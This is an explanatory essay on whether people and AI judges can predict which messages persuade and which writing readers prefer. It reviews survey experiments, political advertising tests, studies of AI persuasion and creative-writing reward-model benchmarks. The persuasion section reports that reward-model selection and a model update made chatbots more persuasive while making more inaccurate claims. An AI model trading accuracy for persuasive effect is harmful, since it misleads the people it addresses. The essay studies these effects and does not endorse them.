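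Amabile's judges had to work independently, but most readers see reviews, bestseller lists and star ratings before they open a book. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested the effect of this kind of information with music. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

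Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these people at random into eight "worlds" with separate download counts. All the counts started at zero, so differences between worlds had to come from chance and people influencing one another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the first group, whose members chose independently.

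In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than when people chose independently. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were the hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The gap in popularity and the disagreement between worlds both grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Another run with 2,930 people from a quite different population gave similar results.

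Within any one of these worlds, listeners seemed to agree about which songs were good, and an observer who saw only that world could have taken the agreement for shared taste. A novel's sales or average online rating may mislead in the same way, although the experiment used songs, which take a few minutes to try and were free for these participants.

Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is much stronger in real markets, where publicity and critics add to it. They suggest that experts fail to predict hits partly because of this influence, and not because they have poor judgement or misunderstand what people like. An editor could know exactly how each reader would respond to a manuscript without influence from others and still be wrong about how well it will sell.

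### Whose verdict should count?

When groups of readers disagree, someone has to choose which group's response a judge should predict. A publisher of popular fiction has good reason to choose the general audience, which Chakrabarty and colleagues consider closer to the book-buying public than MFA writers are. But a 57% majority is a weak guide to what to print, since 43% of readers preferred the other text.

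The classic argument for preferring trained readers comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume takes seriously the sceptical view that no feeling about a poem can be mistaken, because a feeling makes no claim about anything beyond itself. He answers that some people perceive more than others, and illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say the wine is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

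Hume thought a good critic has this kind of delicacy, along with good sense, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He took the joint verdict of such critics as the standard of taste. On this view, the trained readers' verdict on the prompted passages should count for more if they had read enough to recognise stock phrases that still seemed fresh to other people. An MFA is some evidence of practice and comparison, but not of freedom from prejudice, and it might even create prejudices.

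The key settles the argument about the wine because anyone can see it, whatever they thought of the taste. Arguments about a poem can't be settled by such plain evidence. Hume relies instead on general principles that critics can draw from works that have pleased readers for centuries, so his case for the critics depends partly on the test of time.

Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, points out that Hume seems to propose several standards, including rules, the decisions of critics, the response of an ideal spectator and the test of time, while suggesting that there is only one. These standards can conflict, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use Hume's critics as judges. Hume thought the essayist Joseph Addison so superior to John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, that it was absurd to rank them as equals. Many critics today would put Bunyan first. If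 the critics of 1757 and the test of time disagree, Hume's theory needs a further reason to prefer one of them. The same uncertainty applies to a trained panel's verdict on a new story.

When writing is for one reader alone, she is the obvious authority on whether it is good. Hume, too, finds no fault in a man who prefers Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50. If someone asks a language model for a poem to read in bed, it doesn't matter that strangers would disagree about its quality.

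The agreement ceiling can also rise when a judge is told which reader it is predicting. In the 70:30 example, if each reader's preference is stable, a judge that has learned a reader's taste could match that reader every time, which a judge trained only on pooled verdicts could not do. The only remaining limit is the reader's own inconsistency. If a reader departs from her usual choice one time in ten, no judge can match her more than 90% of the time on average.

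## Can anyone tell in advance what will persuade?

People who write to persuade usually know whose response counts and what response they want. A charity that wants a ban on fur can show its leaflet to one random group of voters and nothing to another, then ask both groups how strongly they support a ban on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average is 54 in the group that saw the leaflet and 51 in the other, the leaflet's persuasive effect is 3 points.

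With an outcome like this, researchers can test whether people who write persuasive messages for a living can predict which messages will work. They can also test whether an AI judge's forecasts match what readers do, and whether a writer improves when guided by those forecasts.

### Professionals and the public

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether people who work in American politics can tell in advance which messages will persuade. They collected 172 written messages that practitioners had already used, for instance in voter guides or on politicians' social media accounts. The messages covered 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt and increasing border security. One message for legalising cannabis cited a poll in which 66% of Americans supported legalisation. The researchers measured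 the messages' effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, some of whom read messages on three issues while a control group read none.

They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

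The practitioners did have a more realistic idea of how small a message's effect usually is. The public expected much larger effects, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Knowing the typical size of an effect doesn't help in choosing between messages. Suppose two messages raise support by 1 and 3 points. A consultant who predicts 2 points for both is off by 1 point on each but has no basis for choosing between them. Someone who predicts 10 and 12 is off by 9 points on each but still picks the better message.

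*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) illustrates the same problem. In one experiment, 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted how much each of 53 programmes would increase visits to a chain of gyms. The paper compared their predictions with a rule that predicted no effect for any programme. Such a rule can be more accurate on average than experts who overestimate the effects, but it can't identify the best programme.

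### How bad are the forecasts?

Some of the poor performance may come from sampling error in the survey, which produced 67,215 answers for 172 messages, or at most about 390 per message. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, the average for each message has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If one message truly raises support by 2 points and another by 3, the second would do better in the survey only about 68% of the time, so a forecaster who always knew the truth would seem to be wrong on nearly a third of such pairs. This limits a forecaster's measured accuracy, just as the agreement ceiling from the previous section limits a judge's score.

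Somebody had also thought these messages good enough to publish. Practitioners might easily recognise a disastrous message and still be unable to rank publishable ones. But once a campaign has thrown out its worst drafts, the useful skill is ranking the rest.

Other forecasters have done better. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect attitudes to masks among Republicans and Democrats. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But every group overestimated the effects, and the forecasters expected the messages to work better on Democrats, whose attitudes hardly changed.

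*Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* found that academics were better at spotting interventions that would fail, and practitioners at spotting those that would succeed. A charity that can afford only one campaign therefore has reason to ask academics which proposals to drop. If it can test 20 ideas cheaply and mainly fears missing a good one, practitioners may be more useful.

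### What makes an advertisement work?

Predicting which message will persuade best is possible and useful only if some messages persuade more than others. An archive of political advertising shows that they do. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the technology company Swayable to test their video advertisements. Viewers saw either an advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

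Political scientists later analysed all 146 experiments, which covered 617 advertisements. Measured effects would vary even if every advertisement were equally good, because each had a different sample of viewers. The researchers therefore estimated how much variation remained after allowing for sampling error.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
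| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The differences between advertisements were small in absolute terms, but the standard deviation was about half the average effect. So it was common for an advertisement to be 50% more effective than average, which is a large difference for a campaign that spends millions on airtime.

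The researchers then tried to explain the differences. Assistants recorded features that academics and consultants believe matter, such as whether an advertisement was negative, gave new facts, aimed to arouse anger or enthusiasm, or included a testimonial. The researchers tested 39 possible relationships between these features and the advertisements' effects, and only one was consistent and statistically significant across elections. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements did more to improve viewers' opinion of the candidate, though not their intention to vote for her. The assistants barely agreed about which advertisements were pushy. Together, the main features explained at most about a third of the variation in effects, and in some elections they explained none.

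Features associated with success in 2018 failed to predict it in 2020, so a checklist that was accurate for one election could have misled a consultant in the next. A viewer's overall impression might still predict persuasion better than a list of features, but the practitioners' forecasts give little reason to expect that.

### How much is a forecast worth?

A campaign can make several advertisements and air the one its judge rates highest. How much this helps depends on the judge and on how much the advertisements differ. If both true effects and ratings follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement over an advertisement picked at random is

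gain = r × m × σ

Here r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The number m is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average, about 1.54 when n is 10.

Suppose σ is half the average effect, as it roughly was in the Swayable archive, and the campaign makes ten advertisements.

| Judge's correlation with true effects | Expected gain over a random choice |
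|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 77% |

Even a judge with a correlation of 0.1 does better than chance, but an 8% gain may not cover the cost of making nine extra advertisements, so the judge may not be worth consulting.

Campaigns can instead test advertisements on real viewers. The 2018 standard deviation of 1.5 points was only about 0.03 standard deviations of viewers' answers. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 17,400 viewers per advertisement. But a campaign, like the author choosing between drafts, can act on much weaker evidence. Simulations based on the archive suggest that a US Senate campaign should spend roughly 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements.

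Those simulations assume that differences between advertisements in a survey shrink in proportion when the advertisements air. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Policy advertisements that did better in one survey test also tended to do better when researchers tested them again six months later, so the differences do last at least for a while.

### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

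It is easier to ask people how persuasive a message is than to measure whether it changes their minds. Their ratings often correlate with attitude change, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people think better of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

Suppose two leaflets arguing for the fur ban are each read by 60 supporters of the ban and 40 opponents. The first tells supporters what they like to hear. Supporters give it nine out of ten, opponents give it three, and nobody changes their mind. The second addresses the worries of people who work in the fur trade. Supporters find it dull and give it six, opponents give it five, and four opponents change their minds. The first leaflet has the higher average rating, 6.6 compared with 5.6, even though only the second persuades anyone.

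A reader who rates a leaflet's persuasiveness may be saying how much she liked it, or guessing how it would affect other people. People can easily mistake her rating for a measurement of the leaflet's effect, because she belongs to the audience. This also matters for reward models, since most learn from what people say they prefer.

### Can a language model forecast persuasion?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested both writing and judging persuasive arguments in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Crowd workers and several versions of Claude wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects such as the regulation of AI companions. Other people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its persuasiveness score was the average change in their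 ratings.

Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, wrote arguments that did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the human ones. But when Anthropic used models instead of human readers to score persuasiveness, the models' scores correlated poorly with people's. The company suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or not understand social situations well enough.

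People's responses to these arguments were hard to predict even from other people's responses, which may explain why the models seemed able to produce persuasive text but not to recognise it. The data Anthropic released include 795 pairs of people who read the same argument and had started with the same level of support. The two people's changes of opinion correlated at only about 0.2. They changed by exactly the same amount in 52% of pairs, but most people didn't change at all, so guessing "no change" every time would have been right 65% of the time.

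If two readers' scores correlate at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three readers a reliability of about 0.43. Even a perfect forecaster could expect a correlation with Anthropic's scores of only about 0.66, the square root of 0.43. The real limit may be lower, because part of the 0.2 probably comes from readers starting at the same rating. For example, two people who both start at 7, the top of the scale, can't move higher whatever they read.

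Three OpenAI models did about as well on these data as another reader would. After a regression to correct their tendency to overpredict change, they predicted a person's exact change between 43% and 53% of the time. Anthropic's negative result is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Three readers per argument were enough to compare groups of arguments, but too few to test well whether anyone can judge a single one.

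Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported much better forecasts in 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, and the 476 effects it predicted correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. The correlation was at least as high for unpublished experiments, so the model can't simply have memorized the results.

This is strong evidence that a language model can predict something about how people respond, but it doesn't show that the model could choose the best of ten leaflets. When experiments cover many subjects, some effects are large and others are close to zero, and a forecaster can get a high correlation by telling those apart. The practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study had the harder task of comparing messages that professionals had written for similar purposes. A fair comparison would have people and models judge the same messages.

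### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

A practical way to test a judge is to let it choose what a writer says and then measure whether the audience responds more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run across three experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with language models that tried to persuade them about political issues. Participants gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

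The researchers tried two ways of learning from successful persuasion. In the first, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

For the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations. It read a conversation up to a given point and predicted how far the participant's opinion would move. It was trained on measured changes of opinion rather than on preferences. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one predicted to move opinion furthest. The persuading model stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the choice of replies.

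| Models | Method | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two open Llama models | Imitation | +0.26 points (not significant) |
| Two open Llama models | Best of 12 replies | +2.32 points |
| Commercial models | Best of 12 replies | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Commercial models | Best of 20 replies | +0.80 points |

For the smaller Llama model, selection raised the effect of a conversation from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The reward model must therefore have distinguished better replies from worse ones before the participant saw them. This is direct evidence of useful judgement about persuasion, and the practitioners' forecasts provide no comparable evidence.

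The weaker results for the commercial models don't necessarily mean that the reward model judged their replies badly, because a small σ reduces the gain as much as a small r. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial developers' extensive training makes a model's replies more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. Increasing the candidates from 12 to 20 would explain little, because it raises m only from about 1.63 to 1.87. The reward model also chose among replies to one set of instructions, and choosing among replies written with different strategies might have produced a larger gain.

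It is less clear why imitation did so little. One possible reason is that each conversation had only one participant, whose opinion may have moved a long way because the arguments were good, because she was easy to persuade, or because she answered carelessly the first time. The most successful conversations will include all of these cases, so a model trained to copy them also learns from some that succeeded by chance. A reward model trained on over 50,000 conversations, both successful and unsuccessful, can average out much of this chance variation.

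The researchers also tested theories of persuasion by telling models to use particular strategies and found, as with the advertisements, that theory was a poor substitute for testing. Instructions to give facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies with academic support, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first), did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

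Information about the individual listener helped surprisingly little. Some versions of the reward model received the participant's age, education, politics and reasons for their original opinion. The average gain across all personalisation methods was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. Information about the reader can in principle improve a judge's predictions, but for these arguments either people didn't differ much in what persuaded them, or their differences had little to do with the information the model received.

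### More persuasive and less accurate

The reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so it was not designed to favor true statements. Using it to select the Llama models' replies reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

Other factors reduced accuracy more. OpenAI's own update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made the model 3.5 points more persuasive and cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 points. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

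False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, did predict persuasion, and a model pushed to produce more of them apparently gets more of them wrong.

An outside judge could check accuracy in these experiments, and an AI fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. A developer could therefore require a minimum level of accuracy as well as a predicted change of opinion. Developers choose what to measure, and if they measure only persuasion, they won't see the resulting loss of accuracy.

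### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, motivated debaters. The study, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covered 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy issues to argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

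| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople chosen by tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The tournament itself selected people by measurement. It began with 1,154 ordinary people, and the researchers kept roughly the tenth who changed other people's opinions the most. Those winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. Not all of this difference came from selecting for talent, because the winners also had more practice and better pay.

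The experiments compared how well AI models and debaters persuaded people. The models didn't have to predict which message would work, and their instructions to provide information came from the earlier experiments, so some of the work of judging what would persuade was done before the conversations began. A lead over debaters therefore can't show that the models would be better at predicting what will persuade.

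Two follow-up conditions come closer to separating judgement from production. In one, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's view, and ask what the AI would have said at any point. Until then they had had no feedback on how persuasive they were. Political consultants are probably normally in the same position, since they can't tell from an election result which leaflet helped.

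Coaching raised the debaters' effect by an estimated 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant but doesn't rule out a useful improvement. The debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation after coaching, which suggests that they had understood what worked. But they still wrote only 59 words per message, compared with the AI's 294, and took nearly two minutes to write each one, while the AI replied in under a second. They may have become better at judging what to say but been unable to type it fast enough.

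In the other condition, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to a human pace and limited its messages to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the AI had chosen much better arguments than the debaters, some of its lead should have survived, especially since its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7. The unfamiliar length limit may have hurt it, but the simplest reading is that its advantage came mostly from speed and volume.

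A persuader who can't tell in advance which claims will work can compensate by making more of them. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of moving a listener, and the chances are independent. A persuader who makes 12 claims, as the slowed AI did on average, has a 46% chance of making at least one that works. With the unrestricted AI's 37 claims, the chance is 85%. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for why the number of claims predicts persuasion so well. Two others are that every claim adds a little, or that listeners take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

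Feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough for people to catch up with AI. Professional canvassers learn at once whether a conversation has produced a donation, and those in the experiment on political opinions had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. When 18 canvassers and an AI asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. However, the canvassers were used to raising money in person, and some of that experience may be of little use in a text chat.

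For the donations, the researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, instead of giving it the instructions it had used to change opinions. An earlier study had found this approach effective for getting people to take political action. It had also found that conversations full of information, which are good at changing opinions, are less good at producing such action. A judge trained to predict opinions could therefore choose the wrong message for a fundraiser.

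Measured persuasiveness also depends on when the measurement is made. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered the political questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable for either. A reward model trained on answers given minutes after a conversation therefore learns mainly to predict changes of mind that don't last a year.

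## How well do AI judges recognise good creative writing?

A reward model for persuasion can learn from measured changes of opinion. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of how good a story is, so researchers usually test a judge by giving it two texts and checking whether it picks the one people preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Two large tests of this kind seem to contradict each other. In one, small reward models matched readers' preferences 78% of the time, and writing out their reasoning first made them less accurate. In the other, scalar reward models averaged only 52.7%, and the only reward model that did very well reasons before it answers.

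### Learning from Reddit's votes

The 78% comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026). *LitBench* uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

Vote counts depend on timing as well as quality, because a story posted an hour after the prompt has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. In 65.25% of these pairs, the more popular story was also longer, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing the longer story. To prevent this, the researchers discarded pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer.

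The corrections improved training as well as testing. A small reward model trained without the time correction levelled off at 65% on the corrected test. One trained without the length correction levelled off at 70% and nearly always preferred the longer story. Both had at least nine times as much training data as the model trained with the corrections.

Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories and compared them with AI judges. The final test has 2,480 pairs of newer stories, posted since 2023, with an average length of 550 words.

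| Judge | Agreement with Reddit's votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
| Generative reward model, reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judge | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as AI judge | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 as AI judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as AI judge | 58% |

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 58% as an AI judge, and another model of the same size scored 78% after training on Reddit votes. Much larger commercial models scored in between, so training on Reddit users' preferences seems to have mattered more than general ability.

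The votes are noisy, so it is hard to say how good 78% is. A story with 14 votes could count as better than one with 10, but if two equally popular stories shared 24 votes, chance alone would split them 14:10 or more unevenly about 54% of the time. Many pairs have much larger gaps. Still, no judge could reach 100%, and nobody has measured the highest agreement possible on these pairs.

Fein and colleagues also looked for features that predict which story wins. Stories with a character's inner thoughts, self-referential storytelling or dark humour tended to do better, while those with sustained first-person narration or long explanations of an invented world tended to do worse. The researchers take this as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality. The votes could equally reflect the taste of one forum, since first-person narration isn't a flaw in itself. In an earlier version of the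 paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) cited reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

### Outside Reddit

In a test of the scalar reward model on new stories, readers preferred the story it ranked best to the one it ranked worst 56.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The readers were 46 people in the US and UK, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair.

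That is a small margin, given that the best and worst of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart if the model's scores follow a normal distribution. Someone using the model to pick the best draft would care more about how that draft compares with an average one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, readers would prefer the top-ranked story to the average story only about 53% of the time, if the average story lies halfway between the extremes.

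The reward model may not be the only reason for the poor result. Two models answering the same prompt 64 times may produce very similar stories, and the readers may have disagreed with one another. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers agreed so little about prompted AI passages that the highest achievable accuracy in predicting their choices was between 55% and 66%. According to the earlier version of Fein and colleagues' paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance on the new pairs.

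The researchers also tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly edited drafts of AI text. It scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. A judge that predicts how one audience responds to one kind of text can therefore be almost useless for a different audience and kind of text.

### Texts without obvious faults

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell good writing from mediocre writing when neither text contains obvious mistakes. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, from eight genres including fiction, poetry and advertising copy.

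Language models wrote all the texts. An automatic screen removed about 15% of them for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish. The test included a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

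The screening left some obvious differences between the preferred and rejected texts. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the gap. The median rejected Chinese text scored 1, the rubric's mark for writing with "significant issues" such as a rigid template or the wrong language. Some pairs may therefore have been easier to judge than the researchers intended.

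Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models that other developers had already trained.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
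| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

They also tested 14 AI judges, which averaged 53.9%. The best in English, Doubao-1.5-Pro from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 68.7%.

According to Ying and colleagues, the scalar models' average of 52.7% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English. That is far above chance, since random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score within about three points of 50% in 95 tests out of 100. AceMath-7B scored slightly below 50%, which is less surprising for a reward model developed for mathematics.

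The table also seems to contain an error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, and in the eighth they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match so closely, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. At least for English, this undermines the finding that a scalar model with 27 billion parameters judged no better than smaller ones.

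Only one of the three generative reward models achieved the 81.8% that the abstract reports for such models, and only in English. The three averaged about 65% over both languages. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, and in English the better of them was level with RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B and RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B are the same size and both reason before giving a verdict, yet their English scores are 25 points apart. Something other than reasoning must explain most of that difference, perhaps the language models they started from.

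### Genres with eleven pairs

Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%, though both scores appear in the results for Chinese poetry. They conclude that models have memorised narrow rules for each genre instead of learning general principles of good writing.

Nearly every score for that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, such as 18.2% (2 out of 11) or 81.8% (9 out of 11). So the genre probably has only 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 for each of its finer categories. A judge that tossed a coin for each of 11 pairs would score between 18.2% and 81.8% about 99% of the time.

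The same method gives 11 pairs for scripts, 13 for role-playing, 47 for non-fiction and between 105 and 184 for each of the remaining four Chinese genres. The sizes add up to exactly 600, which suggests that the method works. With these sizes, a judge with a true accuracy of 50% in every genre would typically show a standard deviation of nine or ten points between genres. The reported standard deviations for the four scalar models in Chinese average ten points, so sampling error could account for all of the variation.

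Sampling error explains less of the variation across genres in English, where even the smallest genres seem to have 23 to 29 pairs. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about seven points, and all 14 AI judges varied more than that. Thirteen of the 14 scored below 50% on English scripts. Because they all judged the same 23 or so pairs, these low scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirteen, but they do suggest that the judges shared a preference about scripts that the annotators did not have.

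### Does written reasoning help?

The two benchmarks' accuracy results are easier to reconcile than their findings on reasoning. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on data from the same forum that supplied the test, while Ying and colleagues used reward models that other developers had trained for other purposes. The Reddit model's scores on other writing tests show how much accuracy a reward model can lose when it is tested on something it wasn't trained for.

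The Reddit experiment provides better evidence on reasoning than WritingPreferenceBench because it is a controlled comparison. Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same votes with and without written reasoning. Adding reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, a drop too large to be chance with 2,480 test pairs. The models in WritingPreferenceBench differ in their training data and starting point as well as in whether they reason. The results for its 14 AI judges don't support the case for reasoning either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, and Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

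One limitation of the Reddit experiment is that its reward models learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which matched Reddit's votes on only 70% of pairs. Imitating a more accurate model, or training to find explanations that lead to correct verdicts, might have given a different result. The content of an explanation may matter too, since AI judges were more often right when their explanations discussed the plot.

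It is also possible that reasoning helps with one benchmark's labels and hurts with the other's. Several differences between the benchmarks could produce this:

- **Source of the labels.** The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench applied a written rubric, and a judge can work through similar criteria in words. Reddit's readers voted without having to explain themselves, so a judge that looks for reasons may settle on ones that had nothing to do with the vote.
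- **Type of rater.** The annotators practised on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements, which probably made their verdicts more uniform and easier to explain. Forum members choose which stories to open and can see what other people liked.
- **Origin of the texts.** People wrote the Reddit stories, and language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench. Spotting a formulaic structure may be a task that reasoning helps with, and it is probably more useful for AI text.
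- **Choice of pairs.** Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths of winners and losers but kept stories with weaknesses of other kinds. Ying and colleagues removed faulty texts but left the winners longer on average.

Nobody has tested these explanations by giving the same reward models, with and without reasoning, both kinds of label for the same texts.

Another way to study the effect of reasoning is to compare judges that reason with one that can't write any reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted mark and no text, with three 2026 language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges marked essays, dialogues and other short texts against rubrics. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was significantly better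 in four and significantly worse in four. The tasks did not include fiction, but the results give little reason to expect reasoning to have a large effect in either direction.

### Newer judges and the order of the texts

Most of the judges in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing them each pair twice, once in each order, and averaging the results.

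Showing both orders reveals position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. A judge that picks the first text both times has contradicted itself, and it will be right once and wrong once. If a judge does this on a share b of pairs and has accuracy a on the rest, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − b) × a + b / 2

The last column of the table solves this equation for a, assuming that the judges rarely called a tie.

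| Judge | Agreement with annotators | Verdict changed with order | Agreement when verdict did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

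The newer models did no better than the best judges of 2025. Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 67% and 65% on the full benchmark, though with a different prompt. Chen and colleagues did not include models from Anthropic or Google, so their results don't show how well the best current judge would do. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by about two points, which is within sampling error. A rubric made almost no difference to any judge except GPT-5.2, which gained nearly five points.

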